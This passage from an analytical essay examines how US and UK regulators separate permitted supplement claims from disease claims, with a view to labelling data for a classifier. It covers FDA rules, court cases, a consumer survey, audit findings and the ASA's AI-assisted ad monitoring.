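| Promote | "Helps promote digestion" | "Promotes low blood pressure" |
| Improve | "Improves absentmindedness" | "Improves joint mobility and reduces joint inflammation and pain" |
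| Relieve | "Relieves stress and frustration" | "Relieves crushing chest pain" |
| Prevent | Prevention of nausea caused by motion | "Prevents irregular heartbeat" |

The permitted motion-sickness claim comes from a list of uses for over-the-counter drugs and includes "treatment" as well as "prevention". The FDA also permits a claim to treat or prevent nighttime leg cramps. A filter that blocked these words would wrongly block both claims and miss most of those in the right-hand column. Adding a list of disease names would still miss claims such as "herbal Prozac" and "crushing chest pain", which name no disease.

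Some words are still evidence of a disease claim. The FDA says that "improving" often suggests an abnormality, so a claim to improve a function is more likely to be a disease claim, though a claim to improve memory is usually acceptable. The Commission on Dietary Supplement Labels, which Congress created to advise on these claims, warned in 1997 against "restore" and "correct" where the abnormality implies a disease. According to the FDA, the Commission also told sellers not to use "drug-related terms" such as "treat" and "prevent". The FDA's 2002 guide treats these words as disease claims only if their context implies an effect on a disease, so a specification copied from the Commission's advice would be stricter than the FDA's.

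### Whether Congress banned only express claims

A rule against express claims alone would be simpler to apply, and many commenters argued that Congress had written one. They based this partly on a difference in the statute's wording. A structure/function statement "may not claim" to treat or prevent a disease, whereas the drug definition covers products "intended for use" in treating or preventing one.

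The FDA knew of no authority for reading "claim" as "express claim". It also argued that this reading would not help sellers even if it were correct, because clause (B) of the drug definition still covers supplements. The agency had applied that clause to implied claims for more than 50 years, with support from the courts, so a product with an implied disease claim would still be an unapproved drug. This second argument depends on clause (B) covering implied claims.

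The commenters' second premise was that Congress must have wanted sellers to mention disease prevention, because DSHEA includes findings about supplements and prevention. Those findings show that Congress was interested in prevention, but not that it wanted prevention claims to go unreviewed. The FDA pointed out that sellers can make such claims as authorized health claims.

The third premise was that the disclaimer solves the problem. On this view, Congress knew that sellers can describe many treatments as effects on the body, and required the disclaimer so that nobody would be misled. The FDA imagined a label with a promise to prevent bone fractures in post-menopausal women and a disclaimer denying any intention to prevent disease. It thought consumers would probably ignore the disclaimer. It complained that the commenters had no evidence that a disclaimer cancels an implied disease claim,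 but it cited no evidence for its own prediction.

A more technical argument relies on the opening words of the provision on structure/function claims, "For purposes of paragraph (r)(1)(B)". That paragraph governs health claims, including those made "by implication". *Petition for Reconsideration and for Stay of Action* (2000), by the food and drug law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, argues that the opening words exempt some claims that would otherwise need authorization as health claims. The firm wanted to spare ordinary claims such as "calcium helps build strong bones" from the notice and disclaimer. But if that reading is right, Congress allowed some claims that imply a link to disease.

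The FDA had already rejected this reading in the preamble, a month before the petition. It said the opening words were only a caution against treating the two categories as the same. It also noted that two commenters had drawn opposite conclusions from the opening words, which suggested the words were ambiguous. The agency's interpretation seems strained, since Congress could have said that more plainly. Even so, the firm's reading would lift only the requirement for health claims. The same provision still excludes claims to treat or prevent a disease, and clause (B) still applies.

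Commenters also appealed to the purpose of DSHEA, which was to give consumers more information. The FDA found it "illogical" that Congress would bar sellers from making disease claims expressly but let them imply the same claims. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes compromise by banning only the explicit form of something. Clause (B) gives the FDA a stronger argument.

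A rule against only express claims would also leave it unclear which claims are covered. In 1999 the FDA gave "shrinks tumors of the lung" as an example of an implied claim, but two commenters said it was express because "tumor" is a synonym for cancer. Others suggested prohibiting claims about direct manifestations of a disease, or about measurements that stand in for it. The FDA agreed that all of these are disease claims, but noted that none of the suggested tests would cover "antibiotic" or "Herbal Prozac."

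### How much discretion context leaves

Commenters charged that prohibiting implied claims gave the FDA "unlimited discretion". They complained especially about the tenth criterion, which covers any statement that "otherwise suggests an effect on a disease or diseases". A trade association called it a catch-all that would let the agency prohibit any claim. The FDA replied that the other nine criteria were examples based on past experience, and that it needed a provision for kinds of implied claims it had not yet seen. It would still have to show that a statement implied an effect on a disease.

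The FDA is also limited by its burden of proving that a product is misbranded and by the many published examples, which make it harder to rule against claims it has approved. Context can help a seller, as it does with "Soothing Sleep" and laxatives for occasional constipation. These cases suggest that the agency does not use context only to classify supplements as drugs, contrary to one commenter's suspicion.

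But the examples don't always make the next decision predictable. To show how far the catch-all might reach, commenters offered the claim "ginger supports the cardiovascular system by inhibiting leukotriene and thromboxane synthesis" and explained that these substances are associated with platelet aggregation. The FDA said that this did not appear to be a disease claim, but in the same document it ruled that "inhibits platelet aggregation" is a disease claim. The ginger claim describes an earlier step in the same process, and the agency did not explain why that made it acceptable.

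Harrison (2000), in *The Regulatory Year in Review*, complained that many of the letters the FDA sent to companies after the rule appeared to contradict it, such as those objecting to bone density claims. His column represents the industry's side, and the rule's preamble does prohibit one such claim, for post-menopausal women. Whether a letter about bone density contradicts the rule therefore depends on the claim's exact wording and audience.

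So the agency's discretion has limits, but a seller can't use the criteria to prove that a claim is safe. A statement may meet none of the first nine criteria and still be a disease claim under the tenth. The FDA also reserves the right, in appropriate circumstances, to treat a supplement as a drug when its labeling carries only structure/function claims but other evidence shows that the seller intends it for disease. A classifier that examines only the sentence therefore checks only part of what the FDA may consider.

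### The advantage of vague wording

Some commenters objected that the rule rewards claims nobody can test. They said no adequate study could show that cranberry extract "supports healthy urinary tract functioning". A trial could show that it reduces the number of urinary infections in people prone to them, but a seller who reported that result would be making a disease claim. They made the same complaint about St. John's wort, a herb that sellers may say "supports mood", and thought companies should be able to test it on people with depression.

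The FDA conceded that some permitted claims use terms with no clear scientific meaning, and that others might need studies of very large populations because they concern maintaining health in people who are already well. But it replied that these difficulties do not change the statute, and that allowing disease claims because they are easier to prove would turn the law "on its head".

The FDA also denied that the permitted claims were impossible to test, saying that a company could study a product's effect on mood changes short of clinical depression. That is a reasonable answer for St. John's wort, but the agency did not describe a comparable study for cranberry extract. It is harder to say what better urinary function would mean in someone without an infection.

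A more exact claim about the urinary tract has the same problem. One commenter asked about "deters bacteria from adhering to the wall of the bladder and urinary tract", which describes a mechanism a laboratory could examine. The FDA classed it as a disease claim because it implies preventing infection. The FDA's reply is a sound reading of the statute, but the commenters were right about the incentive. A company with a good trial showing fewer infections must either seek the FDA's permission to report that result on the label or use "helps promote urinary tract health", which tells the customer less about what the trial found.

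## Whose understanding of a claim decides its meaning

A seller can print "supports heart health" on a bottle of fish oil without FDA approval, but a shopper may read it as a promise that the oil prevents heart attacks. Anyone preparing reference labels for a classifier has to decide whose reading counts. There are three candidates under US law: the seller, whose intent a court infers from evidence; an expert, who applies the FDA's criteria; and the ordinary consumer.

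### The seller's objective intent

The drug definition depends on what a product is "intended for". 21 CFR 201.128 defines this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labeling. Objective intent is what a seller's words and conduct show, whatever the seller claims to have had in mind. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's composition and the circumstances of its sale.

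The FDA defended this broad approach, citing dozens of cases, when it last amended the regulation in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (Federal Register, 2021). In a 1985 case, an appeals court found that products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the vendors meant buyers to use them as cocaine substitutes. In a 2001 case, people were accused of selling unlabeled balloons of nitrous oxide in the parking lot at a rock concert. The court thought the missing labels might even strengthen the case against them, since buyers could learn all they needed to know from the setting. The FDA also cited sellers who put the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs into products labeled as "all natural" or "herbal" supplements.

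Claims matter most when the product itself has little effect. A court held in 1963 that honey was a drug because its seller had promoted it as a panacea, although nothing else about honey suggested it was a drug.

Some commenters wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency replied that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". Four dissenting Supreme Court justices had made the same point in 2000, while the majority left the question open. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review observed that courts have judged intended use by the maker's promotional claims in all but a few cases with unusual facts. That is compatible with the FDA's position that courts have almost never excluded other evidence. For an ordinary supplement company, the label and advertising will usually be most of the evidence.

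Customers' use of a product counts for less. In its 2000 preamble, the FDA accepted that consumer use alone can establish a product's intended use only if people use it "predominantly or nearly exclusively" for that purpose. Fish oil does not become a drug just because some people take it to prevent heart attacks. But a seller's knowledge of such use can still count alongside other evidence. Under the 2021 text, the maker of an approved drug is not treated as intending an unapproved use merely because it knows doctors use the drug that way. The text includes no such protection for supplement makers.

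### The expert and the criteria

A reader needs to know some medicine and the agency's earlier decisions to apply the FDA's ten criteria. One commenter complained that the agency was judging claims subjectively and should have used market research to find out whether the claims confused anyone. The FDA answered that the law does not require such research, that testing every possible claim would be impractical, and that it had long experience in interpreting labels. It called the revised criterion on symptoms, which no longer depends on what consumers would recognize, "an objective standard".

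The FDA's experts still consider how consumers will understand a claim. The heart symbol and "inhibits platelet aggregation" count as disease claims partly because of what experts predict consumers would infer from them. This method requires few resources, and other reviewers can follow it by consulting the published examples, but it has no way to detect a wrong prediction.

### The consumer's net impression

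In advertising law, the consumer's understanding of a claim decides its meaning, not the advertiser's intent. Staff guidance that the FTC published in 2022 tells advertisers to consider an ad's "net impression", which is what reasonable consumers take from all of its elements together, including the text, product name and images. If an ad has more than one reasonable interpretation, the advertiser needs evidence for each. The FTC also considers the intended audience, because some groups, such as terminally ill people, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure.

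Surveys can help establish an ad's net impression, and so can copy tests, in which researchers show people the ad and ask what it conveyed. The FTC's staff say many implied claims are clear enough without either. In one of their examples, an ad for a supplement called "Cold Away" promises a stronger immune system and a healthy nose and throat in winter, and shows people sneezing. The staff think the ad probably conveys that the product prevents colds, and that the words about noses and throats in winter would convey this even without the name and pictures.

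Finding a disease claim has different consequences at the FTC than at the FDA. The FTC applies the same steps to every health-related claim, whether the FDA would call it a structure/function claim, a health claim or a drug claim. An advertiser who implies a disease benefit needs adequate scientific evidence for it but not the FTC's advance approval. Reading ads broadly therefore burdens an honest advertiser less than it would under the FDA's rule, where a disease claim can make the product an unapproved drug. A classifier that finds disease claims by net impression and then blocks them all would combine the FTC's broad reading with the FDA's severe consequence.

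### "Supports heart health" under each test

An expert applying the FDA's criteria would normally allow "supports heart health" because it mentions an organ but no disease or symptom, much like the permitted claim "helps promote urinary tract health".

The seller's intent can't be determined from the phrase alone. Suppose the company has written a memo telling its sales staff to recommend the fish oil to people recovering from heart attacks. The memo would be evidence that the company intends the product for use against disease, even though the label has not changed. Without the memo or similar evidence, the phrase would probably not show that intent.

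Shoppers never see the memo, so it doesn't affect how they understand the label. They might read the phrase as a disease claim even if the company is innocent and the expert has approved it. A recent experiment tested whether they do in almost exactly this case.

### What 4,403 adults inferred from labels

Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, ran two randomized online surveys of US adults in early 2024. The first, with 2,239 people, used a mock label for fish oil. Each participant saw one of four versions, which differed only in the claim:

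- "supports heart health"
- "supports cognitive function"
- "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", with a statement on the back, in smaller type, that the research is "supportive, but not conclusive"
- no health claim

Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the product may help reduce the risk of conditions including heart attack, heart failure, stroke and dementia. The researchers counted the two highest ratings as belief in a benefit. They included osteoporosis and cancer as controls because a claim about the heart or brain should not change what people believe about the product's effect on those two diseases.

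When the fish oil label carried no claim, 53.9% of respondents thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 62.5% when the label said "supports heart health". For heart failure, the figures were 50.7% and 59.0%. The share who expected a lower risk of dementia rose from 39.6% with no claim to 47.4% with "supports cognitive function". The share who thought the product would improve memory in people who already had dementia, which is a belief about treatment, rose from 40.5% to 48.0%. Beliefs about osteoporosis and cancer did not differ between the labels.

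The effect came mainly from people who did not already take fish oil. Among them, "supports heart health" raised the heart attack figure from 43.3% to 56.0%. Regular users showed no statistically significant differences, probably because they had made up their minds before seeing the label.

To remove the influence of earlier beliefs, Assadourian and colleagues gave another 2,164 people a label for a fictional supplement, "Viadin H", again in four versions.

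| Phrase on the Viadin H label | Expected a lower risk of heart attack | Expected a lower risk of dementia |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart Health" | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| "Supports Heart Function" | 40.5% | 17.1% |
| "Brain Health" | 20.2% | 34.5% |
| "Supports Cognitive Function" | 23.3% | 33.3% |

People inferred a disease benefit from the organ or function that the label mentioned. They did so about as often when the phrase had no verb as when it used "supports."

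No participant saw a Viadin H label without a claim, so the 20-point gap is between a heart label and a brain label. The paper describes it as the increase from putting "Heart Health" on a new supplement, which the data don't support. Mentioning the brain may have made people less likely to expect a heart benefit than a label without a claim would have, in which case "Heart Health" adds less than 20 points. It would add more if any health phrase makes a product seem generally beneficial. The fish oil survey included a label without a claim, so its smaller figure of 8.6 points is the better estimate of the phrase's effect, at least for a familiar product.

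The participants belonged to an opt-in survey panel. More than 55% had a college degree, compared with 32% of the general population, and about 80% took supplements, compared with 56%. Some people credited Viadin H with preventing cancer or osteoporosis, which no label suggested, so some answers were probably careless. The questions also named the diseases, so a shopper who would never have connected "heart health" with heart attacks had to consider the connection to answer, and "may help" is an easy standard to meet. These problems inflate the percentages more than they inflate the differences between randomized groups. The surveys measured what people said they believed and did not test whether the labels would change what anyone bought or took.

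### What the result means for the permitted phrases

Assadourian and colleagues conclude that the law should not treat phrases such as "heart health" as structure/function claims, and should require the same review of evidence for them as for health claims. Their survey makes the FDA's distinctions harder to defend as a reflection of how consumers understand claims. The agency prohibits a picture of a heart because people connect it with preventing heart disease, and people evidently make the same connection when they read such phrases.

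"Supports heart health," which needs no permission, produced about as much belief in a disease benefit as the third fish oil label, which named coronary heart disease in a claim that the FDA has to review. Of the people who saw "supports heart health," 62.5% expected a lower risk of heart attack, compared with 60.3% of those who saw the third label, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

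That doesn't necessarily make the phrase a disease claim under current law. Congress allowed claims about the structure and function of the body, and most claims about an organ will probably make some people think of that organ's diseases. If every such inference counted, few structure/function claims would be allowed. A consumer test should also measure how much the phrase increases belief in a disease benefit, compared with a label that makes no health claim. More than half of the participants believed that fish oil prevents heart attacks even when the label claimed nothing, so a rule based on the total share of believers would treat even that label as making a disease claim.

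Reference labels depend heavily on which question annotators answer. Under the FDA's criteria, "supports heart health" is a permitted claim. If annotators are instead asked whether a reasonable consumer would think the product prevents a disease, many will say yes, and their labels will conflict with the FDA's published examples. Either question can be legitimate, but mixing answers to both in one set of labels would train a classifier on contradictions.

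### Pearson and the case for disclaimers

The third fish oil label exists because of a lawsuit. In the 1990s the supplement marketers Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw asked the FDA to authorize four health claims, including "Consumption of omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of coronary heart disease." The FDA refused because it did not find significant scientific agreement for them. It also would not allow weaker claims with a disclaimer, because it doubted that consumers could tell which claims were preliminary.

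In *Pearson v. Shalala* (Silberman, 1999), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the First Amendment's protection of commercial speech and ruled for the marketers. Under the Supreme Court's test, the government may ban commercial speech that is inherently misleading. To restrict speech that is only potentially misleading, it must show that it has a substantial interest, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that the fit between the two is reasonable. The FDA's interest in preventing consumer fraud satisfied the first two requirements, but the agency failed the third by refusing to consider disclaimers, which might prevent the deception while letting consumers have the information.

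For a claim about folic acid, the court suggested the disclaimer "the evidence in support of this claim is inconclusive". It did not rule out the FDA banning a claim outright when the evidence against it outweighs the evidence for it. The government had never said that these products were dangerous, as Silberman stressed that April when the full court declined to rehear the case, so a claim for a hazardous supplement might fare differently.

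*Pearson* also required the FDA to explain what "significant scientific agreement" meant, and the FDA published guidance on the term in response. The court let the agency develop the standard case by case, but a classifier has to apply some version of it as soon as it is in use.

The FDA was slow to accept the rest of the ruling. In October 2000 it again refused the folic acid claim, even with a disclaimer, calling it "inherently misleading", and proposed four alternatives. The marketers sued again, and in 2001 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in *Pearson v. Shalala*. Judge Kessler, who had sided with the FDA in the first case, wrote that the agency had "at best, misunderstood, and at worst, deliberately ignored" parts of the appeals court's opinion. Her order let the agency draft the disclaimers and did not allow the marketers to use the claim without one.

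Qualified health claims came out of this dispute. The FDA issues a letter saying that it does not intend to object to such a claim, rather than authorizing it in the ordinary sense. The letter covers only wording of the kind the agency has considered.

### Whitaker and the limit of that argument

*Pearson* concerned claims about reducing the risk of a disease. Julian Whitaker, a doctor, and others tried to extend it to a claim about people who were already ill. They wanted to say that saw palmetto, a palm extract, "may improve urine flow" and relieve other symptoms of mild BPH, the prostate enlargement whose status the FDA and the herbal industry had disputed. (The court said that "almost half" of men over 50 have it, which would make it uncommon under the FDA's one-half test.) The FDA refused to allow the claim because it considered a claim to treat an existing disease always a drug claim,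 and thought only claims about prevention could be health claims.

Williams (2004), writing for the same appeals court in *Whitaker v. Thompson*, upheld the refusal. He agreed that Whitaker's claim fit the wording of the health-claim provision, which covers any statement that "characterizes the relationship" of a nutrient to a disease. But the claim also fit the definition of a drug, and Congress had not said how to classify claims that meet both. A literal reading of the provision would have let sellers submit even "Folate cures cancer" as a health claim, since it also characterizes a relationship between a nutrient and a disease.

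Because the statute was ambiguous, the court asked only whether the FDA's interpretation was reasonable. The agency had noted that every example of a health claim in the legislative history involved prevention. It also argued that sick people are more vulnerable than healthy ones, and that a man whose symptoms improve may put off a doctor's visit that would have revealed prostate cancer. Williams thought none of the FDA's reasons was "a knock-down argument" but that together they were enough. To the objection that treatment and prevention overlap, he replied that people can distinguish day from night despite dusk.

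This deference to agencies came from the *Chevron* decision, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. The Court said that earlier holdings based on *Chevron* remain in force, so *Whitaker* still stands. But a court facing the question for the first time today would have to interpret the statute itself.

The constitutional part of *Whitaker* rested on intent, not on *Chevron*. The trial court had reasoned that the claim was unprotected because selling the product with it was unlawful. Whitaker fairly called this circular, since only the claim made the sale unlawful. Williams repaired the argument by treating the label as evidence of intent. The government may require testing before anyone sells a drug, whether a product is a drug depends on its intended use, and the First Amendment allows the government to use speech as evidence of that intent. On this view, the FDA was preventing the sale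 of an untested drug and used the label only to identify it as one. A disclaimer about weak evidence would not have helped Whitaker, because it would not have changed the extract's intended use.

The court's reasoning also connects the seller's intent with the consumer's understanding. The court described labeling as evidence that sellers intend consumers to buy and use the product for a particular purpose. Sellers normally expect consumers to understand the label, so consumers' understanding is some evidence of the seller's intent.

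### Whether disclaimers change what people understand

*Pearson* assumes that disclaimers can work. The FDA took a different view of the disclaimer required on structure/function claims, which states that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease. A label that also implied a disease claim would contradict itself, and the agency took this as a sign that Congress meant to exclude implied disease claims. The agency added that if Congress had thought the disclaimer sufficient, it would not have gone beyond requiring it and prohibited disease claims.

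This argument about the statute is sound whether or not anybody reads the disclaimer. The two disclaimers also serve different purposes. "The evidence is inconclusive" weakens the claim it accompanies without contradicting it, while "Not intended to prevent any disease" contradicts an implied disease claim. A court could believe that the first kind informs people and still doubt that the second can cancel a message on the front of the bottle.

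The label survey offers limited evidence on the first kind. The qualified claim raised belief in a lower risk of heart attack from 53.9% to 60.3%, so some people inferred a benefit despite the small print on the back. But no group saw the same claim without the small print, and belief might have risen further if it had been missing. The survey did not measure the effect of the mandatory disclaimer, because the researchers did not show people the same structure/function claim with and without it.

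The FTC's staff are skeptical of both kinds. They say consumers tend to hear "promising" or "preliminary" as praise, and that "may" and "helps" do not convey that the evidence is weak. A disclosure is inadequate if a "significant minority" of consumers still take away the misleading claim. A disclosure also cannot directly contradict a claim, so an ad that says a supplement treats diabetes is still deceptive even if it prominently displays the supplement disclaimer. These are the staff's judgments about hypothetical ads, not experimental results.

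The staff think some disclosures work. They would probably accept an ad that describes an herbal tea as a centuries-old digestive remedy and adds, just as prominently, that no scientific evidence shows it works. Adding a testimonial from a customer whose upset stomach improved instantly could make that disclosure ineffective. For nasal strips that reduce snoring, they recommend a warning right beside the claim, in type of the same size, that the strips do not treat sleep apnea.

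By that standard, the supplement disclaimer is unlikely to correct a misleading claim, because it may appear in tiny type, connected only by an asterisk to a claim in much larger letters. It could still help clarify an ambiguous phrase such as "supports heart health" by favoring one of two readings. Reviewers should give a clearer claim, such as "relieves crushing chest pain", the same label with or without the disclaimer.

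## How consistently the line has been enforced

The FDA checks few supplements and almost never announces that a claim is acceptable, so a classifier's reference labels can't treat every claim it hasn't objected to as permitted. Labeling every claim it has objected to as a disease claim would also require the agency to have applied its criteria evenly. Britain's advertising regulator looks at far more claims because software screens the ads first, and it has published estimates of how often that software is wrong.

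### From courtesy letter to injunction

The FDA's mildest tool is the courtesy letter, which it usually sends when it objects to a notice. A warning letter is more serious. It lists the violations and asks the company to correct them, and the FDA posts it on its website. If the company does nothing, the government can go to court to seize the product or get an injunction against selling it, and can also prosecute.

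The FDA can use these stronger tools once it learns that a supplement carries a disease claim, because it then treats the product as an unapproved drug, according to *Dietary Supplements* (2012), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). But the FDA often doesn't learn of the claim. Companies need no approval to sell a supplement, so the agency had no complete list of the products on the market. At the time of the audit, it did not monitor supplements in shops at all and monitored those on the internet only to a limited extent.

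Each notice that a company sends the FDA contains the text of the claim, but when the Inspector General asked for the notices on 127 supplements, the FDA could find letters for only 21. Its staff had scanned the letters into files that could not be searched by keyword and had filed the paper copies by date. Eleven of the 21 letters listed claims that did not match the product's label, although the companies may have sent other letters that the FDA could not locate. The public dockets should now make notices easier to find, but a notice records only what a company told the FDA, and the label may carry different claims.

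The FDA has less power over permitted kinds of claims that lack evidence. It can ask a company for its studies, but the company may refuse, and in court the agency has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. In *Dietary Supplements*, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA ask Congress for authority to review the evidence, and the FDA said it would consider the idea. The report's online record lists the recommendation as "Closed Unimplemented" on May 31, 2017.

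In its comments on the audit, the FDA said it would continue to focus mainly on disease claims because they pose the greatest threat to public health. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means a vague or unsupported claim may stay on the market for years without anyone at the agency judging it.

### What the Inspector General found on labels

In an earlier review of supplement labels, the Inspector General's office reported in March 2003 that structure/function claims are often unclear about what a supplement is for. The Tan Sheet covered the report under the headline *Structure/Function, Health Claims Often Indistinguishable, OIG Report Finds*. An unclear claim isn't necessarily unlawful, so this finding does not show how many labels broke the rule.

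The 2012 audit did count violations. After consulting the FDA, the investigators chose two of the fastest-growing parts of the supplement market and bought 127 products, 67 marketed for immune support and 60 for weight loss. They bought 67 of the 127 in pharmacies, supermarkets and supplement shops in New York, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle, and the other 60 from websites found through three search engines. They aimed for variety and did not seek out products that seemed to break the rules. Every product carried at least one structure/function claim, and together they carried 378.

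The HHS Office of Inspector General found prohibited disease claims on 26 of the products it bought, or 20%, and no disclaimer on nine, or 7%. However, its breakdown by type lists disease claims on 17 immune products and 11 weight-loss products, for a total of 28, which would be 22%. These figures can't be generalized to the whole market. The investigators had no list of all supplements from which to draw a random sample, and they said their findings applied only to the products they had bought.

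Most of the published examples of disease claims are easy to classify. One label promised "a cure for every ailment". Others claimed to defend against heart disease and diabetes, or listed cancer and HIV among the conditions that might benefit. A keyword filter would have caught several of them, and no careful reader of the FDA's rule would have defended them. At least some of the disease claims on the market therefore did not result from the rule's ambiguity.

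Two of the immune products are harder to tell apart. The Inspector General gave "Contains natural cancer fighters, boosts immune system, helps prevent colds, flu" as an example of a disease claim. The examples of structure/function claims include a label with the phrases "boosts the immune system" and "supports breast, prostate, cardiovascular, vision, skin and colon health". The immune system wording is permitted, so the labels were categorized differently because of their other words. But breast, prostate and colon are the sites of three very common cancers. An expert who applies the FDA's criteria would probably pass the second label because it mentions only organs, while a reviewer who asks what a shopper would infer might not pass it.

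The audit's methods section does not explain how the reviewers settled cases like this, or how often two of them would have agreed. The 20% figure reflects one office's reading of the rule. A reading that gave more weight to what consumers infer would probably have produced a higher figure from the same bottles.

The same difficulty affects complaints that the FDA is inconsistent, such as Harrison's about the bone density letters. If the FDA treats the same phrase differently in two letters, it may have no settled view, or the rest of one label may have changed what the phrase meant, and the phrase alone isn't enough to tell which.

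The Inspector General asked 104 manufacturers for evidence supporting their claims, and 66 sent 1,624 documents. One company submitted a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper. Of the 557 human studies, only 2% tested the actual product, and 189 concerned a disease. The Inspector General thought the disease studies raised questions about what the claims implied, since a company that defends "supports healthy immune function" with a trial in sick people may intend the claim to be about the disease. A more innocent explanation is that medical researchers mostly study sick people, so a company looking for any trial of its ingredient will often find only trials in sick people.

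### Permitting only the claims on a list

The European Union and Great Britain use the opposite default. A seller there may claim a specific health benefit for a supplement only if regulators have already authorized the claim and entered it in a public register. European law also defines "health claim" more broadly than American law does, to include claims about normal bodily functions, so most American structure/function claims would need authorization. The register contains many of them. For example, the seller of a fish oil with enough of the omega-3 fatty acids EPA and DHA may claim that these fatty acids contribute to the normal function of the heart.

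In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body funded by the advertising industry, applies these rules to ads. The ASA's *Supplementary advice on health claims in ads for supplements* prohibits medicinal claims, which it describes as claims to diagnose, treat or prevent any "disease, injury, or adverse condition". "Adverse condition" is broad enough that it could well cover hot flashes, which the FDA does not count as a disease. As in the United States, authorized claims to reduce the risk of a disease are allowed.

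Non-medicinal claims are either specific or general. A specific claim links a food or ingredient to a particular function and must be on the register. A general claim refers to overall good health or well-being, and the ASA allows it only alongside a relevant authorized specific claim. The table compares how the two countries treat similar statements.

| Claim on a supplement | United States | United Kingdom |
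|---|---|---|
| Promotes weight loss | Permitted kind, if the evidence is adequate | Prohibited |
| Promotes a healthy heart | Permitted kind, if the evidence is adequate | Needs an authorized claim beside it |
| Helps brain function | Permitted kind, if the evidence is adequate | Needs its own authorization |
| Works like a named medicine for a disease | Disease claim | Medicinal claim |

A closed list removes one large source of argument, because the regulator has weighed the evidence before the claim appears and nobody needs to examine the seller's trials afterwards. A reviewer can easily approve a claim that copies the authorized wording and meets the conditions attached to it. Doubtful cases are also clearer, since any unauthorized specific claim is prohibited. In the United States, by contrast, a claim of uncertain status normally stays on the label unless the FDA acts.

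Sellers rarely want to copy the authorized wording, though, because it is dull. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a ruling on an ad that promised a "reduction in tiredness and fatigue". The authorized claim said that the nutrient "contributes to" such a reduction. The ASA decided that leaving out "contributes to" exaggerated the claim, because consumers would take the shorter version as absolute. A language model asked to make the sentence livelier could easily leave out the same two words.

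The line between general and specific claims also causes disputes. In a ruling on ads for supplements made with lion's mane, a mushroom, the ASA treated claims about "brain function" as specific and "support your brain health" as general. Only a general claim can rely on another, authorized claim nearby. Consumers may not notice the distinction, since the Americans whom Assadourian and colleagues surveyed responded almost identically to "Brain Health" and "Supports Cognitive Function". In another ruling the ASA treated even "super mushroom" as a general health claim, which a reviewer could hardly have guessed from a dictionary. It found that the ad broke the code because it contained no authorized claim.

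The list also doesn't say where medicinal claims begin. In 2025 the ASA ruled against five companies whose ads compared their supplements with weight-loss injections that mimic GLP-1, a hormone involved in appetite. The ASA held that the comparison implied similar effects and made the products "medicinal by presentation", according to NutraIngredients' *AI clampdown on ‘faux-zempic’ claims* (2025). The FDA applied the same reasoning to "herbal Prozac". One of the five companies, Ovira, had claimed that its supplement affected the body's production of GLP-1, and the ASA treated that as medicinal too. Out of context, a statement about hormone production looks like a description of bodily function, but that reading is less clear when millions of people know the hormone from the name of a class of drugs.

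Plant extracts are the largest gap in the European list. The European Commission suspended its assessment of botanical claims in 2010, and about 2,000 are still pending. Sellers kept using many of these claims under transitional rules. In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a botanical claim awaiting assessment is prohibited unless the transitional rules cover it. So a classifier for the EU market needs a list of pending botanical claims as well as lists of authorized and rejected claims. It also needs a way to check whether a particular claim meets the transitional conditions, which depend partly on events before 2008.

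A closed list of authorized claims therefore reduces disputes about evidence, and many of the remaining disputes are about paraphrase instead. I think this still helps anyone building a classifier, because whether a sentence means the same as an authorized claim is a narrower question than whether it suggests any disease.

Sellers do not necessarily follow a list of rules. EMARKETER's *Bogus health ads surge across Facebook, hitting EU users* reports that the research group Reset Tech found more than 350,000 Facebook ads launched between 2023 and 2026 that used unfounded medical claims to sell 390 supplements to people in the EU. Some promised to cure diabetes or psoriasis. American law also prohibits such claims, so the number is better evidence of how hard it is to police online ads than of the merits of either design.

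The ASA's own sanctions work mostly by damaging a company's reputation. The regulator depends on advertisers to cooperate, and their responses vary. According to NutraIngredients' *Menopause claims back under the spotlight following ASA review* (2026), the supplement brand Lunera withdrew two ads and hired outside regulatory help, while Minerva Wellness and Nova, which had presented their products as working like medicines, did not reply to the regulator.

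### Software that reads the ads first

The ASA finds many of these ads with its Active Ad Monitoring system, a working classifier for an advertising code. The ASA describes three stages. Software first captures ads from social media, search engines and websites. Machine-learning models then pick out ads relevant to a topic or likely to have a particular problem, and the ASA increasingly uses large language models for this step. Each week the ASA's experts receive an organized list of these ads with an explanation of the possible problem in each, and decide what to do.

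The system processed 28 million ads in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* puts the 2025 figure at more than 60 million, while the annual report from the ASA and CAP (the committee that writes the advertising code) puts it at "nearly 60 million". The regulator still leaves every decision about action to its staff because it does not think AI can make the careful judgments involved.

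The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes the regulator's first test of a language model on an entire section of the code, the alcohol rules. Staff collected almost 6,000 ads and set up the model as a policy-prompted classifier by giving it the rules, examples from past rulings, and further principles that the experts use. The model analyzed the text and images of each ad and flagged ads likely to break a rule, with reasons. Experts reviewed every flagged ad and a sample of the others.

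Experts found a possible breach in about 40% of the ads the classifier flagged (its precision). The classifier flagged about 65% of all problem ads (its recall).

Suppose 40 of 1,000 ads have a problem, which is close to the rate the ASA estimated for alcoholic drinks. With 65% recall, the model flags 26 of the 40 and misses 14. With 40% precision, those 26 are among 65 flagged ads, and the other 39 are acceptable. An expert who reads only the flagged ads saves a great deal of time and still finds 26 problems. Automatically blocking all 65 would block more acceptable ads than bad ones and still let about a third of the bad ones through.

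The model did better on definite rules than on those that call for judgment. Ads for alcohol-free drinks must state the alcohol content prominently, and about 48% of them had a possible problem, nearly always because that statement was missing or unclear. Checking for the statement is easier than deciding whether "The night of your life" on a poster implies that alcohol leads to social or sexual success. The experts estimated that about 2% of alcohol ads were very likely to break the code, and they put about another 2% in a borderline group that would need further investigation.

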